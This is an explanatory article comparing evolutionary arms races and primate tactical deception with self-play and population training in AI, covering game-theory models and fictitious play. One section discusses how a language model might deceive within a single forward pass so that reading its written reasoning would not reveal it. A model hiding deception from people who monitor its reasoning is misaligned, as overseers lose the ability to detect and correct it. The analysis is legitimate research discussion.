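# Self-play and population training compared with social arms races in evolution

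## Arms races among social animals and training by self-play

In both evolutionary social arms races and machine learning by self-play, a learner improves against opponents that are also improving. An animal that competes with members of its own species for food and mates does better if it is a little cleverer than they are, and its descendants then have to compete with each other. Similarly, when a program trains by playing a game against a copy of itself, its opponent learns whatever it learns. Biologists have used social arms races to explain the intelligence of monkeys and apes. Computer scientists have used self-play to build programs that play backgammon, Go and poker about as well as the best humans, or better. The comparison is also useful for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because much of what they have learned about strategy and deceit comes from text that people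 wrote.

### Arms races and the Red Queen

In 1979 the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another. Faster predators, for example, change the selection pressure on their prey. If the prey evolve a counter-adaptation that changes the selection pressure on the predators in turn, the two may escalate without any obvious stopping point. This process, in which each side's improvement creates pressure on the other to improve, is called an arms race.

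The sides of an arms race may be unevenly matched. A hare that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on hares and they may out-evolve the foxes. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. An arms race may also end. One side may drive the other extinct, or reach its own optimum and so prevent the other from reaching one. Both may settle where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees may have done. Or the race may cycle without ever settling.

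A few years earlier, the American biologist Leigh Van Valen had arrived at a related idea from fossils. Several journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper, so Van Valen founded a new journal and published it there in 1973. As Solé (2022) explains in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, Van Valen found that the number of species in a related group still alive after a time $t$ fell as $N(t) = N_0 e^{-\delta t}$, with a constant extinction rate $\delta$. An old lineage was therefore as likely as a new one to die out in the next million years, which is odd if adaptation makes lineages steadily better at surviving. Van Valen proposed that much of any species' environment consists of other species, which also evolve, and that their gains keep cancelling its own.

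The name "Red Queen" comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Queen tells Alice that in her country you have to run as fast as you can just to stay in the same place. In *The Red Queen Principle*, Heylighen (1993) gives the example of trees in a forest. Each tree gets more sunlight by growing above its neighbours, so all of them grow taller. On average, they collect the same sunlight as before but put far more resources into their trunks.

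Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) note in *Running with the Red Queen* that later researchers questioned the fossil evidence for Van Valen's law of constant extinction. In December 2025, Nautilus reported that a University of Zurich team had refuted the law for sharks and rays, using data from 20,000 fossils. But the mechanism, in which rivals adapt to each other, does not depend on the law, and biologists have observed it in ponds, fields and test tubes.

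Observed arms races follow at least two patterns. In escalation, later types beat all earlier ones. Camellias with thicker fruit walls keep out more weevils, weevils with longer snouts get through thicker walls, and both traits grow. In cycling, old types become effective again once their rivals have lost the ability to beat them, whether through forgetting or genetic change. Parasites that can infect the most common kind of host spread, while hosts of a rare kind escape and multiply until they become common and parasites adapt to them. The latest hosts resist current parasites better than their ancestors would, but they are not better in general.

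Biologists disagree on what to call escalation and cycling. Brockhurst and colleagues count both as forms of the Red Queen, along with a third in which one species evolves away from its enemy through many traits at once and the enemy follows. Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, use "Red Queen" only for cycling and "arms race" for escalation. In the broad sense, Red Queen dynamics are continual adaptation by rivals that gives neither a lasting advantage over the other.

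A time-shift experiment tests directly whether an arms race is escalating or cycling. Råberg and colleagues describe how researchers expose hosts to parasites from past, present and future generations. If the race is escalating, the newest hosts should resist all the old parasites. The same two species can do either. Brockhurst and colleagues report that a soil bacterium and a virus that infects it escalated for a long time in the laboratory and then switched to cycling, apparently because further resistance would have reduced the bacterium's fitness too much. In soil, where resistance reduces fitness more, they cycled from the start. Engineers test game-playing programs in much the same way, by playing the newest version against old ones.

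### Rivals of one's own species

Climate usually changes slowly, so once an animal's fur is thick enough for the cold, selection for thicker fur stops until the weather changes. Rivals, however, can change which traits are best as they evolve. Before Van Valen, according to Brockhurst and colleagues, biologists pictured evolution in general as being like adaptation to a stable climate, a climb up a hill that ends at the top.

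Dawkins and Krebs thought that arms races between two competing species would seldom escalate, because the species tend to diverge into different ways of living. Two males of the same species can diverge less easily, since they want the same females. They also draw on the same gene pool, so the winner's advantage passes to the next generation of competitors. These conditions don't guarantee escalation, however. Male side-blotched lizards come in three mating types that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and each type becomes common and then rare in turn.

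The psychologist Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, proposed that intelligence itself had escalated in primates. Humphrey began by asking what apes use their intelligence for. Apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but in two months of watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, Humphrey saw almost nothing in their lives that called for such reasoning. The gorillas had plenty of food and few predators. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with sticks, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal.

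Humphrey argued that apes evolved their intelligence to deal with other apes. He used the example of Robinson Crusoe, whose life on the island became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. An animal in a group gains from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring its other members. It has to predict how they will respond to its actions, using evidence that is fleeting, ambiguous, and changed partly by those actions. Like a chess player, it needs to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies. Because its adversaries belong to its own breeding community, any heritable trait that helps an individual outwit the others will spread, and the next generation will face cleverer adversaries. Humphrey called this a ratchet. He expected it to stop only when intelligence became a burden, perhaps when settling each social argument took more time than the animals could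 spare from feeding.

He also saw that the comparison with chess is imperfect, because a chess player wants only to win, while social animals to some extent adopt each other's goals. In game theory, chess is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, while life in a troop is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests only partly conflict.

In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted Humphrey's paper and its forerunners, together with newer studies, in the book *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the claim that competition and alliance within social groups drove the evolution of intelligence in primates and some other animals. Byrne (2018) points out in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* that the name misleads people. Machiavelli advised a prince to be friendly and generous as long as this benefited him, and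 the hypothesis covers grooming, reconciliation and help in fights as much as trickery.

Byrne describes a young monkey that sees an adult with good food and screams as though under attack. The youngster's high-ranking mother drives the adult off, leaving the food for the youngster. This is an example of tactical deception, which means using a normal behaviour in a context where another individual will misread it, to the actor's advantage. The term applies whether or not the monkey intends to deceive.

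Researchers still dispute how much of primate intelligence the hypothesis explains. Tests against brain size have given mixed results, and Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that it does not explain why animals stay in a group whose members exploit them. Byrne himself writes that it cannot be the complete explanation.

### Programs that train against themselves

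Humphrey ended by asking for a laboratory test in which an animal could reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that its own behaviour kept changing. He suggested that the animal's partner in the test might be a computer-controlled "social robot". Computer scientists had already tried the reverse, with the machine as the learner.

Self-play training relies mainly on reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a loop in which the learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation, produces an action, and then gets a number, the reward, that indicates how good the action was. A training procedure adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, nowadays usually a neural network, which is a large formula whose adjustable numbers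 are called weights. Supervised learning, the more common method when Tesauro wrote, needs a teacher to supply the right output for every input. Reinforcement learning needs no such teacher, but the reward may come only at the end of a long game, and the training procedure then has to divide the credit among all the moves.

A game also needs an opponent. In self-play the opponents are current or earlier copies of the agent.

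In 1959, Samuel described an early case of self-play in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. His program looked a few moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine, and scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces. In one mode it played both sides of the board, which Samuel found especially good in the early stages of learning. In another it followed recorded games and compared its own preferences with the masters' moves. It learned to play better than its programmer in eight or ten hours of machine time. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

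Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon got closer to the top. Its neural network takes in a board position and puts out an estimate of how the game will end. The program scores every legal move in this way and plays the best one, for both sides. After each move it shifts the weights so that the last estimate comes nearer to the next:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

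$w$ stands for the weights, $Y_t$ for the estimate at move $t$, and $\alpha$ for a small number that sets the speed of learning. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction to change the weights to raise the estimate at move $k$. The sum applies each correction to earlier positions in the game too, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades as it goes back. At the end of the game the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, so it affects the estimates for the last positions first and gradually improves those for the opening over many thousands of games.

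The network began with random weights, so both sides played at random, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 when people play. It learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces, within a few thousand games and subtler ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games it played at a strong intermediate level, although it was given only the raw position of the pieces.

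That level matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and also used features of the position that he had designed by hand. When he gave the same features to the self-playing network, it played much better than Neurogammon. A later version, which also searched a short way ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

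This is a fairly clean comparison between learning from a record of other people's play and learning by playing, and learning by playing worked better. It is a weak guide to social situations, though, because backgammon is zero-sum, both players see the whole board, and there is nobody to ally with or lie to.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, gave a general account of why opponents help an agent learn. They imagine a lone player who puts black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge, and once the player finds it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia. They call this effect an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that arises because the other agents are also learning.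 An agent meets new situations without having to decide to experiment, because it keeps doing what has worked best and the others adjust until that stops working.

The sequence of challenges can also repeat itself. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, learners may cycle through the same few challenges forever, and an agent that forgets how to beat old strategies allows them to return. Successful systems therefore usually train against many varied older policies as well as the latest one, though how much this helps depends on the game.

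In population training, many different agents learn at once and serve as each other's opponents and partners. This is closer to a troop of monkeys than self-play is, where one network plays a copy of itself. In one version that Leibo and colleagues describe, each subpopulation grows in proportion to its success, so agents with a winning policy soon compete for scarce resources with more agents like themselves. Leibo and colleagues also find autocurricula in cooperation, where solving one problem creates another. For example, a village that saves its pasture by punishing overgrazers must then decide who will take on the work of punishing them.

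Leibo and colleagues use one term, "adaptive unit", for a species, a learning agent and a society, on the grounds that many of the same principles apply whether evolution or learning does the work. On that view the parts of the two processes pair off roughly like this:

| Role | Social evolution | Competitive training |
|---|---|---|
| What acts | Organism | Policy |
| What counts as success | Fitness: how many descendants it leaves | Reward: a score that the programmers choose |
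| One step of change | Generation: some organisms leave more offspring than others | Update: the training procedure adjusts the weights |
| Where new problems come from | Cleverer rivals and allies in the group | Copies of the agent, or other agents in the population |

### Learning from text and learning from opponents

Language models start out differently. In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network learns to predict a body of text that its own outputs never change. The text includes a great deal about social strategy, such as poker manuals, diplomatic history and novels about swindlers. But if the network predicts a bluff badly, no opponent learns to exploit the weakness. Pretraining is therefore closer to Neurogammon's training than to TD-Gammon's self-play.

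A network pretrained on human text lacks an interactive history, in which it acts on others, they respond and adapt, and the results change it. A monkey has such a history through both its ancestry and its own life. The people who wrote the text had one too, and their writing reflects some of what they gained from it. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model's own outputs do affect how it changes. But a model rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems has no adversary. It has been trained on descriptions of social strategy without having to depend on such strategy itself. Competitive training might supply what the model would have gained from an interactive history, or the text might already have supplied most of it.

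Which of these is true matters for judging how a network could deceive. A forward pass is one run of input through a neural network to an output, with no written reasoning in between. TD-Gammon evaluates a position in a single pass through a layer of hidden units. A language model makes one pass for each word or piece of a word it writes. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that reasoning for signs of a plan to mislead. Reading it won't reveal a deception if a single pass produces the misleading word and the written reasoning doesn't mention it.

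To deceive without first spelling out the steps, a network would need weights that already detect when a misleading act would help. Self-play in a game that rewards bluffing could plausibly produce such weights, because the updates strengthen whatever computation produced the winning moves, even if nobody could put that computation into words. A text predictor might have learned a good deal about lying and still need to spell out the steps before it could lie effectively.

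The animal cases suggest that deception may be simpler than it looks. Byrne thinks most recorded deceptions by primates come from animals that already know a lot about their social world and learn quickly from a lucky coincidence, and that the deceiver doesn't need to represent what its victim is thinking. Pretraining may give a language model similar knowledge. If so, a few rewarded successes might be enough to make deception a habit, and the long rivalry that produced primate cunning would be a poor guide to how much competition a model needs.

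## Evolutionary models of cooperation, cheating and intelligence

Humphrey's ratchet is a verbal argument that mostly leaves out the disadvantages of intelligence. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) point out in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* that the human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and uses 20 percent of its oxygen. An animal that outwits its companions gains nothing overall if the disadvantages of the brain it needs outweigh the benefits of extra food and matings. It is also unclear how cheating could last in a group whose members can learn to spot it. Biologists have modelled both problems mathematically by specifying what each individual gains and loses, then calculating or simulating which individuals leave more descendants.

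### Two games about cooperation

McNally and colleagues had small neural networks play two games over many rounds. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating helps only the partner and costs the player who does it, like giving away food. In the snowdrift game both players share the benefit, as in a joint hunt. The name comes from two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other do the shovelling, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. A player in these simulations received the following points:

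| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so both players defect and get 2 points each. They would have got 6 each if both had cooperated. In the snowdrift game, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's move. If a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns $5x + 2(1-x)$ on average and a defector earns $8x + (1-x)$. These are equal at $x = 1/4$, so some cooperation survives even between players who will never meet again. McNally and colleagues report a fraction of 0.23 in their simulations.

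Repeating the game lets a player respond to what its partner did earlier. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. A Pavlov player repeats its own last move if that move scored well, and otherwise switches. Conditional strategies like these need some memory and calculation, unlike a strategy of always defecting.

### Selection for larger networks

Each network received its own payoff and its partner's payoff from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for calculation and up to ten memory nodes that stored the earlier states of the calculation nodes. McNally and colleagues measured a network's intelligence by how many of these nodes it had. A network with none either always cooperated or always defected.

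Each population had 50 networks. In every generation, each network played all the others, and its fitness was its average payoff per round minus a penalty that grew with its number of nodes. Fitter networks were more likely to reproduce, and random mutations changed their offspring's connection strengths and added or removed nodes. Each game had ten runs of 50,000 generations. This is a simple kind of population training that uses mutation and selection instead of reinforcement learning.

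Nobody programmed the strategies, but many that evolved resembled tit-for-tat or Pavlov, often with a longer memory. Some networks retaliated only after two or more defections. Others were false cooperators, which cooperated at first, then switched to defecting, and often cooperated once more after many defections. This comes close to tactical deception because a real cooperator would open the same way, although few people would say that a network with at most 20 internal nodes intends to deceive.

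Selection favoured larger networks most strongly while cooperation was rising above its single-round level. In a prisoner's dilemma population where everyone defects, extra nodes reduce a network's fitness without increasing its payoff. Once some partners cooperate, a network benefits from recognising them and cooperating mainly with those that reciprocate. But if cooperation becomes very common, networks that cooperate unconditionally also do well, and defectors and false cooperators can easily exploit them. Cooperation then falls, and the cycle starts again.

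McNally and colleagues also tested for a runaway effect, in which intelligent strategies increase the selection for intelligence. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks grew stronger as tit-for-tat-like and Pavlov-like strategies became more common, whatever the level of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. The correlation between the frequency of tit-for-tat-like strategies and selection for larger networks was 0.55 under those conditions and −0.09 at lower levels of cooperation. Cooperative strategies gain little when there are few other cooperators to interact with. At low levels of cooperation, "meaner" conditional strategies that mostly defected drove the selection for larger networks instead.

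As the strategies in a population became more complex, selection favoured other complex strategies that could beat them, so no single strategy was responsible for the runaway. With more memory, individuals could recognise a partner's strategy, which made it useful to disguise their own.

This partly supports Humphrey's ratchet. McNally and colleagues measured how strongly selection favoured larger networks, but they report no time-shift test in which late networks play early ones, so the networks could have been cycling through strategies without becoming better players in general. As networks grew, average cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma and barely changed in the snowdrift game, and it varied more widely in both.

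### When deceivers displace cooperators

A year later McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, asked when hiding one's cheating pays. Their model is simple enough to work through by hand. Pairs of individuals from a very large population play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating gives the partner a benefit $b$ and costs the cooperator $c$. Each individual follows one of three strategies:

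- Conditional cooperators (CC) try to cooperate only with other cooperators.
- Honest defectors (HD) always defect and do nothing to hide it.
- Tactical deceivers (TD) also always defect, but they pay a cost $d$ to conceal it, for example by waiting until nobody is watching.

Conditional cooperators make mistakes. They cooperate with an honest defector in a fraction $s$ of their interactions. They fail to recognise a deceiver with probability $q$, and when they do recognise one they still cooperate by mistake in a fraction $s$ of cases. A deceiver therefore gets cooperation from them in a fraction $q + (1-q)s = q + s - qs$ of interactions. If $x$ stands for the share of the population that follows each strategy, the average payoffs per round are:

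$$\pi_{CC} = (b-c)\,x_{CC} - c(q+s-qs)\,x_{TD} - cs\,x_{HD}$$

$$\pi_{TD} = b(q+s-qs)\,x_{CC} - d$$

$$\pi_{HD} = bs\,x_{CC}$$

Suppose that everyone is a conditional cooperator, so $x_{CC} = 1$, and a single deceiver appears. The cooperators earn $b - c$ and the deceiver earns $b(q+s-qs) - d$. Deceivers therefore spread if

$$b(q+s-qs) - d > b - c.$$

To displace the cooperators completely, deceivers must keep their advantage as they become common. When almost everyone is a deceiver, a deceiver loses $d$ per round and a cooperator loses $c(q+s-qs)$. The model assumes that hiding involves a smaller loss than cooperating ($d < c$) and that the benefit of cooperation exceeds the loss ($c < b$). Together with the inequality above, these assumptions guarantee that the cooperator loses more. The payoff gap changes linearly with the mix of the two types, so deceivers also do better at every mix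 between the two extremes.

With $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, cooperators earn 1 per round from each other. An honest defector among them would earn only $1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, so honest defection can't spread. If $q = 0.8$, a deceiver gets cooperation in 0.84 of its interactions and earns $1.26 - 0.1 = 1.16$, more than a cooperator, so deceivers take over. If $q = 0.5$, it gets cooperation in 0.6 of them and earns $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so deceivers die out. Deceivers earn more than cooperators when $q$ is above $2/3$.

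With $q = 0.8$, though, the deceivers' success doesn't last. Once they have replaced all the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, and each still loses 0.1 per round by hiding its defection. Honest defectors earn 0 rather than −0.1, so they replace the deceivers, even though they could not have invaded the original cooperators.

In this model, deception can last only if it works less well as it becomes more common, which biologists call negative frequency dependence. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators who often meet deceivers would learn to spot them, and they use the simplest rule for this, $q = 1 - x_{TD}$. A very rare deceiver almost always goes undetected and earns $b - d$, which is 1.4 with the numbers above, while the cooperators earn 1. As deceivers become more common, cooperators catch a larger share of them.

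Cooperators can spread again among deceivers if $cs < d$, because a lone cooperator then loses less than a deceiver does. (The paper prints this inequality reversed.) In the example the two losses are equal, but a few cooperators soon earn more than the deceivers because they also benefit from each other. The population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers, all earning 0.35 per round. An honest defector would earn 0.15, so it can't invade. Deception persists, but deceivers end up earning about a third of what each individual earned before deception appeared.

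If hiding takes less effort, the deceivers' share at this balance rises. If it rises too far, honest defectors can invade after all, because too few cooperators are left to make hiding worth the effort.

The model's weakness is that it assumes cooperators become better at detection, through the formula for $q$. Neither side evolves better methods, so this is not yet an arms race. McNally and Jackson call for models in which both deception and its detection can become subtler. Their broader prediction, that more cooperative species should deceive more, fit records from 24 primate species.

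Two newer models make different assumptions about how the victims respond. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) have a sender report a coin toss to a receiver. The sender gains if the receiver ends up with the wrong answer, and the receiver gains from the right one. If $x$ is the share of liars among senders and $y$ the share of believers among receivers, then in a very large population

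$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} \propto -y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

Lying spreads among senders while more than half of the receivers believe what they hear, and fewer receivers believe once more than half of the senders lie. The shares of liars and believers oscillate around one half without settling. In a finite population, chance eventually leaves only one strategy among senders and one among receivers.

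The role with less at stake is then more likely to win. This is the opposite of the life-dinner principle, under which hares should out-evolve foxes. The role with more at stake adapts faster, so it tends to settle on one strategy first, and the slower role can then exploit that strategy. Fast adaptation is an advantage only if a population keeps enough variety to change again.

In *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, Hartvigsen (2026) models players who play tit-for-tat but know a neighbour's last move only from the neighbour's own report, which they can't learn to disbelieve. Each player inherits a probability of reporting truthfully. Populations of mixed cooperators and defectors that start with this probability at 0.75 or more become truthful cooperators, who average 24 points over eight games, while those that start below 0.7 become lying defectors,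 who average 20. Both outcomes are stable, so lying can take over permanently in this model, whereas McNally and Jackson's deceivers persist only alongside cooperators.

### Tricks, mates and brain size

Gavrilets and Vose (2006) asked in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* whether a social arms race could enlarge brains, and how quickly. In their simulations, males compete for mates with learned strategies, called memes. Genes control a male's learning ability and the number of memes his brain can hold (his cerebral capacity). Both traits make an individual less likely to survive to adulthood. Males occasionally invent a meme, and others may learn it from them. More useful memes tend to be more complex and therefore harder to learn. The populations had 50 to 150 members, all starting with no learning ability and no cerebral capacity.

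Each meme adds something to a male's competitive strength $m$, and male $i$ beats male $j$ with probability

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\gamma[m(i)-m(j)]}}{1+e^{\gamma[m(i)-m(j)]}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much a given advantage matters. Only the difference in strength counts, so a trick that both males know helps neither of them. As tricks spread, a male has to learn more of them just to keep winning as often as before, which is the Red Queen's situation. Males who win more contests father more offspring. In the standard runs, a male who won every contest would have had ten mates.

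Almost nothing happens for thousands of generations, because the ability to learn memes and the capacity to store them are each useless without the other. A mutation in either trait alone only lowers survival. Both have to appear and last long enough for males to start learning from one another, which takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations with realistic settings. Gavrilets and Vose call the next phase a cognitive explosion. The more memes there are to learn, the greater the advantage of a brain that can learn and hold them, and both traits reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

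Gavrilets and Vose attribute the end of this growth to the lower survival of individuals with large brains. That fits learning ability, which levels off at an intermediate value as lower survival cancels out greater mating success. But cerebral capacity rises close to the maximum they set in advance, averaging 57 out of a possible 64 in one set of runs. Under their survival formula, a brain with the maximum capacity reduces the chance of reaching adulthood by only about 12 percent, which evidently did little to limit capacity. We therefore can't infer from the model where a real arms race would have stopped.

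The memes became simpler over time because simple tricks spread from male to male faster than complex ones. Brains grew because they held more tricks, whereas Humphrey had pictured animals looking further and further ahead. Markov and Markov (2020) argue in *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* that the simulation is an example of "cultural drive", the hypothesis that a growing stock of learned behaviour selects for better learners. The purpose of the behaviour doesn't matter, so toolmaking could have the same effect as trickery.

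Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) agree with this reading of the simulation. In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* they tested the two hypotheses on 280 children in Vancouver, most of them aged three to six. Each child watched one adult divide stickers between two baskets and another adult choose a basket. The child then took over the dividing and played with the same chooser. Children mostly copied the first adult, even when they could have won more stickers by exploiting the chooser's habits. This favours cultural learning, but only weakly, because young children's behaviour today is indirect evidence of what enlarged their ancestors' brains.

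### Possible causes and actual causes

Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, call models like these proofs of concept. They test whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and often expose assumptions that nobody had noticed. Only evidence from nature can show whether real animals meet those assumptions. Gavrilets and Vose likewise write that they aimed to explore whether the Machiavellian explanation is logical and plausible, not to prove it.

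It is especially hard to choose between plausible causes of human brain expansion because it happened only once, in one lineage. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) propose building models that predict actual brain and body sizes, and keeping those that best match fossils and living people. One model they discuss reproduces many of the observations for six hominin species. Individuals in this model use their skills to get energy, whether by foraging alone, cooperating, outsmarting a peer or competing as a group.

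The model in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* can include a social arms race, but it fits the data without one. In the model, brains expand when individuals face a larger share of ecological challenges, such as foraging alone, and when further learning remains useful for longer. Selection acts directly on fertility, and larger brains evolve as a by-product.

This model is a serious rival to the Machiavellian explanation, although it also makes simplifying assumptions, such as that females reproduce by cloning and that the chance of survival does not change with age. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles leave the statistical comparison of competing models for future work. The arms-race models are not ready for such a comparison because they track nodes, payoffs and memes, and none predicts brain weight.

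## When training against oneself makes progress and when it goes in circles

A program that beats its previous version hasn't necessarily become better at the game. It may have found a strategy that works against that one opponent but loses to much earlier versions. The networks that McNally and colleagues evolved may likewise have improved only against the opponents they faced. Whether successive wins add up to progress depends on the game and on which past opponents the learner still plays.

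### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and at each step switches to the best response to its latest version. It switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, but the agent repeats the same three strategies forever.

In 1951 G. W. Brown proposed a method known as fictitious play, in which the agent responds to the average of all its past copies. If it has played rock $R$ times, paper $P$ times and scissors $S$ times, then against that whole record rock would score $S-P$, paper $R-S$ and scissors $P-R$. The agent plays whichever move scores highest. If it settles ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, the first rounds go like this:

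| Rounds so far | Rock, paper, scissors played | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock |

The agent still circles, but each run is two moves longer than the last: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a formula for the totals. After $9k^2$ rounds, the agent has played rock $3k^2-2k$ times, paper $3k^2$ times and scissors $3k^2+2k$ times. With $k=10$, the counts are 280, 300 and 320 out of 900. The shares approach one third each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing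 only their own.

We can also measure how far the average is from safe play by its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a given strategy. After nine rounds, an opponent who always played rock against the agent's average would gain $2/9$, or 0.22 points per round. After 900 rounds, the same opponent would gain $20/900$, or 0.022. Playing a hundred times as many rounds reduces exploitability tenfold.

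In fictitious play, only the average of the agent's past strategies becomes safe from exploitation. Around the 900th round, the agent repeats each move about sixty times in a row, and an opponent who noticed could beat it every time. An engineer therefore has to keep the mixture of past strategies, not just the newest one. Regret minimisation, the method behind many strong poker programs, also relies on averaging over past play.

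Evolution has nothing quite like this archive. An animal gains nothing from being able to beat rivals that died out a thousand generations ago. Old strategies matter only if living animals still use them, as with the three types of side-blotched lizard.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after $t$ rounds the distance from equilibrium, measured by what the players could gain by switching, shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$, the rate in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this, even for games where no ties between equally good moves arise after the first move, by linking three copies of rock-paper-scissors into a game with ten actions where the rate is only $t^{-1/3}$.

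In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that fictitious play can converge even more slowly. For every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, they built a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions in which exploitability falls at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ over $t$ rounds. They worked out the games and proofs with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the main construction in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. With $k=8$, the game has 76 actions, and halving exploitability eventually takes about 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, so we can't infer from them how long an ordinary game takes. But the results show that no single rate of this form holds for all games.

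### Transitive and cyclic games

Rock-paper-scissors is all cycle, while chess players can usually rank one another. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate these two aspects of a game. Let $\phi(v,w)$ stand for how well agent $v$ does against agent $w$, with positive numbers for wins. Since the game is zero-sum, $\phi(w,v) = -\phi(v,w)$. The game is transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result is just the difference in ratings:

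$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

It is cyclic if every agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set $W$ of agents:

$$\int_W \phi(v,w)\,dw = 0 \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. For a few agents, the split can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose program A beats B by 4 points on average, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Each program's rating is its average result against all three, counting 0 against itself, so A is rated 1, B is rated 0 and C is rated −1. The differences between ratings give the transitive game, in which A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. Subtracting these from the actual results leaves the cyclic game, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3 points, as in rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win.

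In this example the cyclic part outweighs the ratings, so a learner that keeps responding to its latest opponent would go from A to C to B and back to A. If the cyclic part were worth 1 point instead of 3, A would beat both of the others, and the learner would stop there. So a game can have a cyclic part without making self-play go in circles.

Self-play relies on the transitive part, because it assumes that an agent that beats its latest copy also beats all the earlier ones. Where this holds, training escalates. One might then ask why an agent needs to play itself at all, since a higher rating improves its results against any opponent. The reason is that real results tend to level off. In the Elo system used for chess, the probability that $v$ beats $w$ is

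$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha[f(v)-f(w)]}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Against a much weaker opponent this is already close to 1, so a small improvement hardly changes the reward and training has almost nothing to work with. A copy of the agent is always about as strong as the agent itself, which keeps the results sensitive to small improvements.

### Adding one best response at a time

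In 2003 Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the double oracle algorithm, which handles cycles by keeping old strategies and choosing how much each one should count. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of strategies for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may use only those strategies. This is usually a mixture.
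3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the other player's mixture.
4. Add these responses to the sets and repeat. Stop when neither response gains anything.

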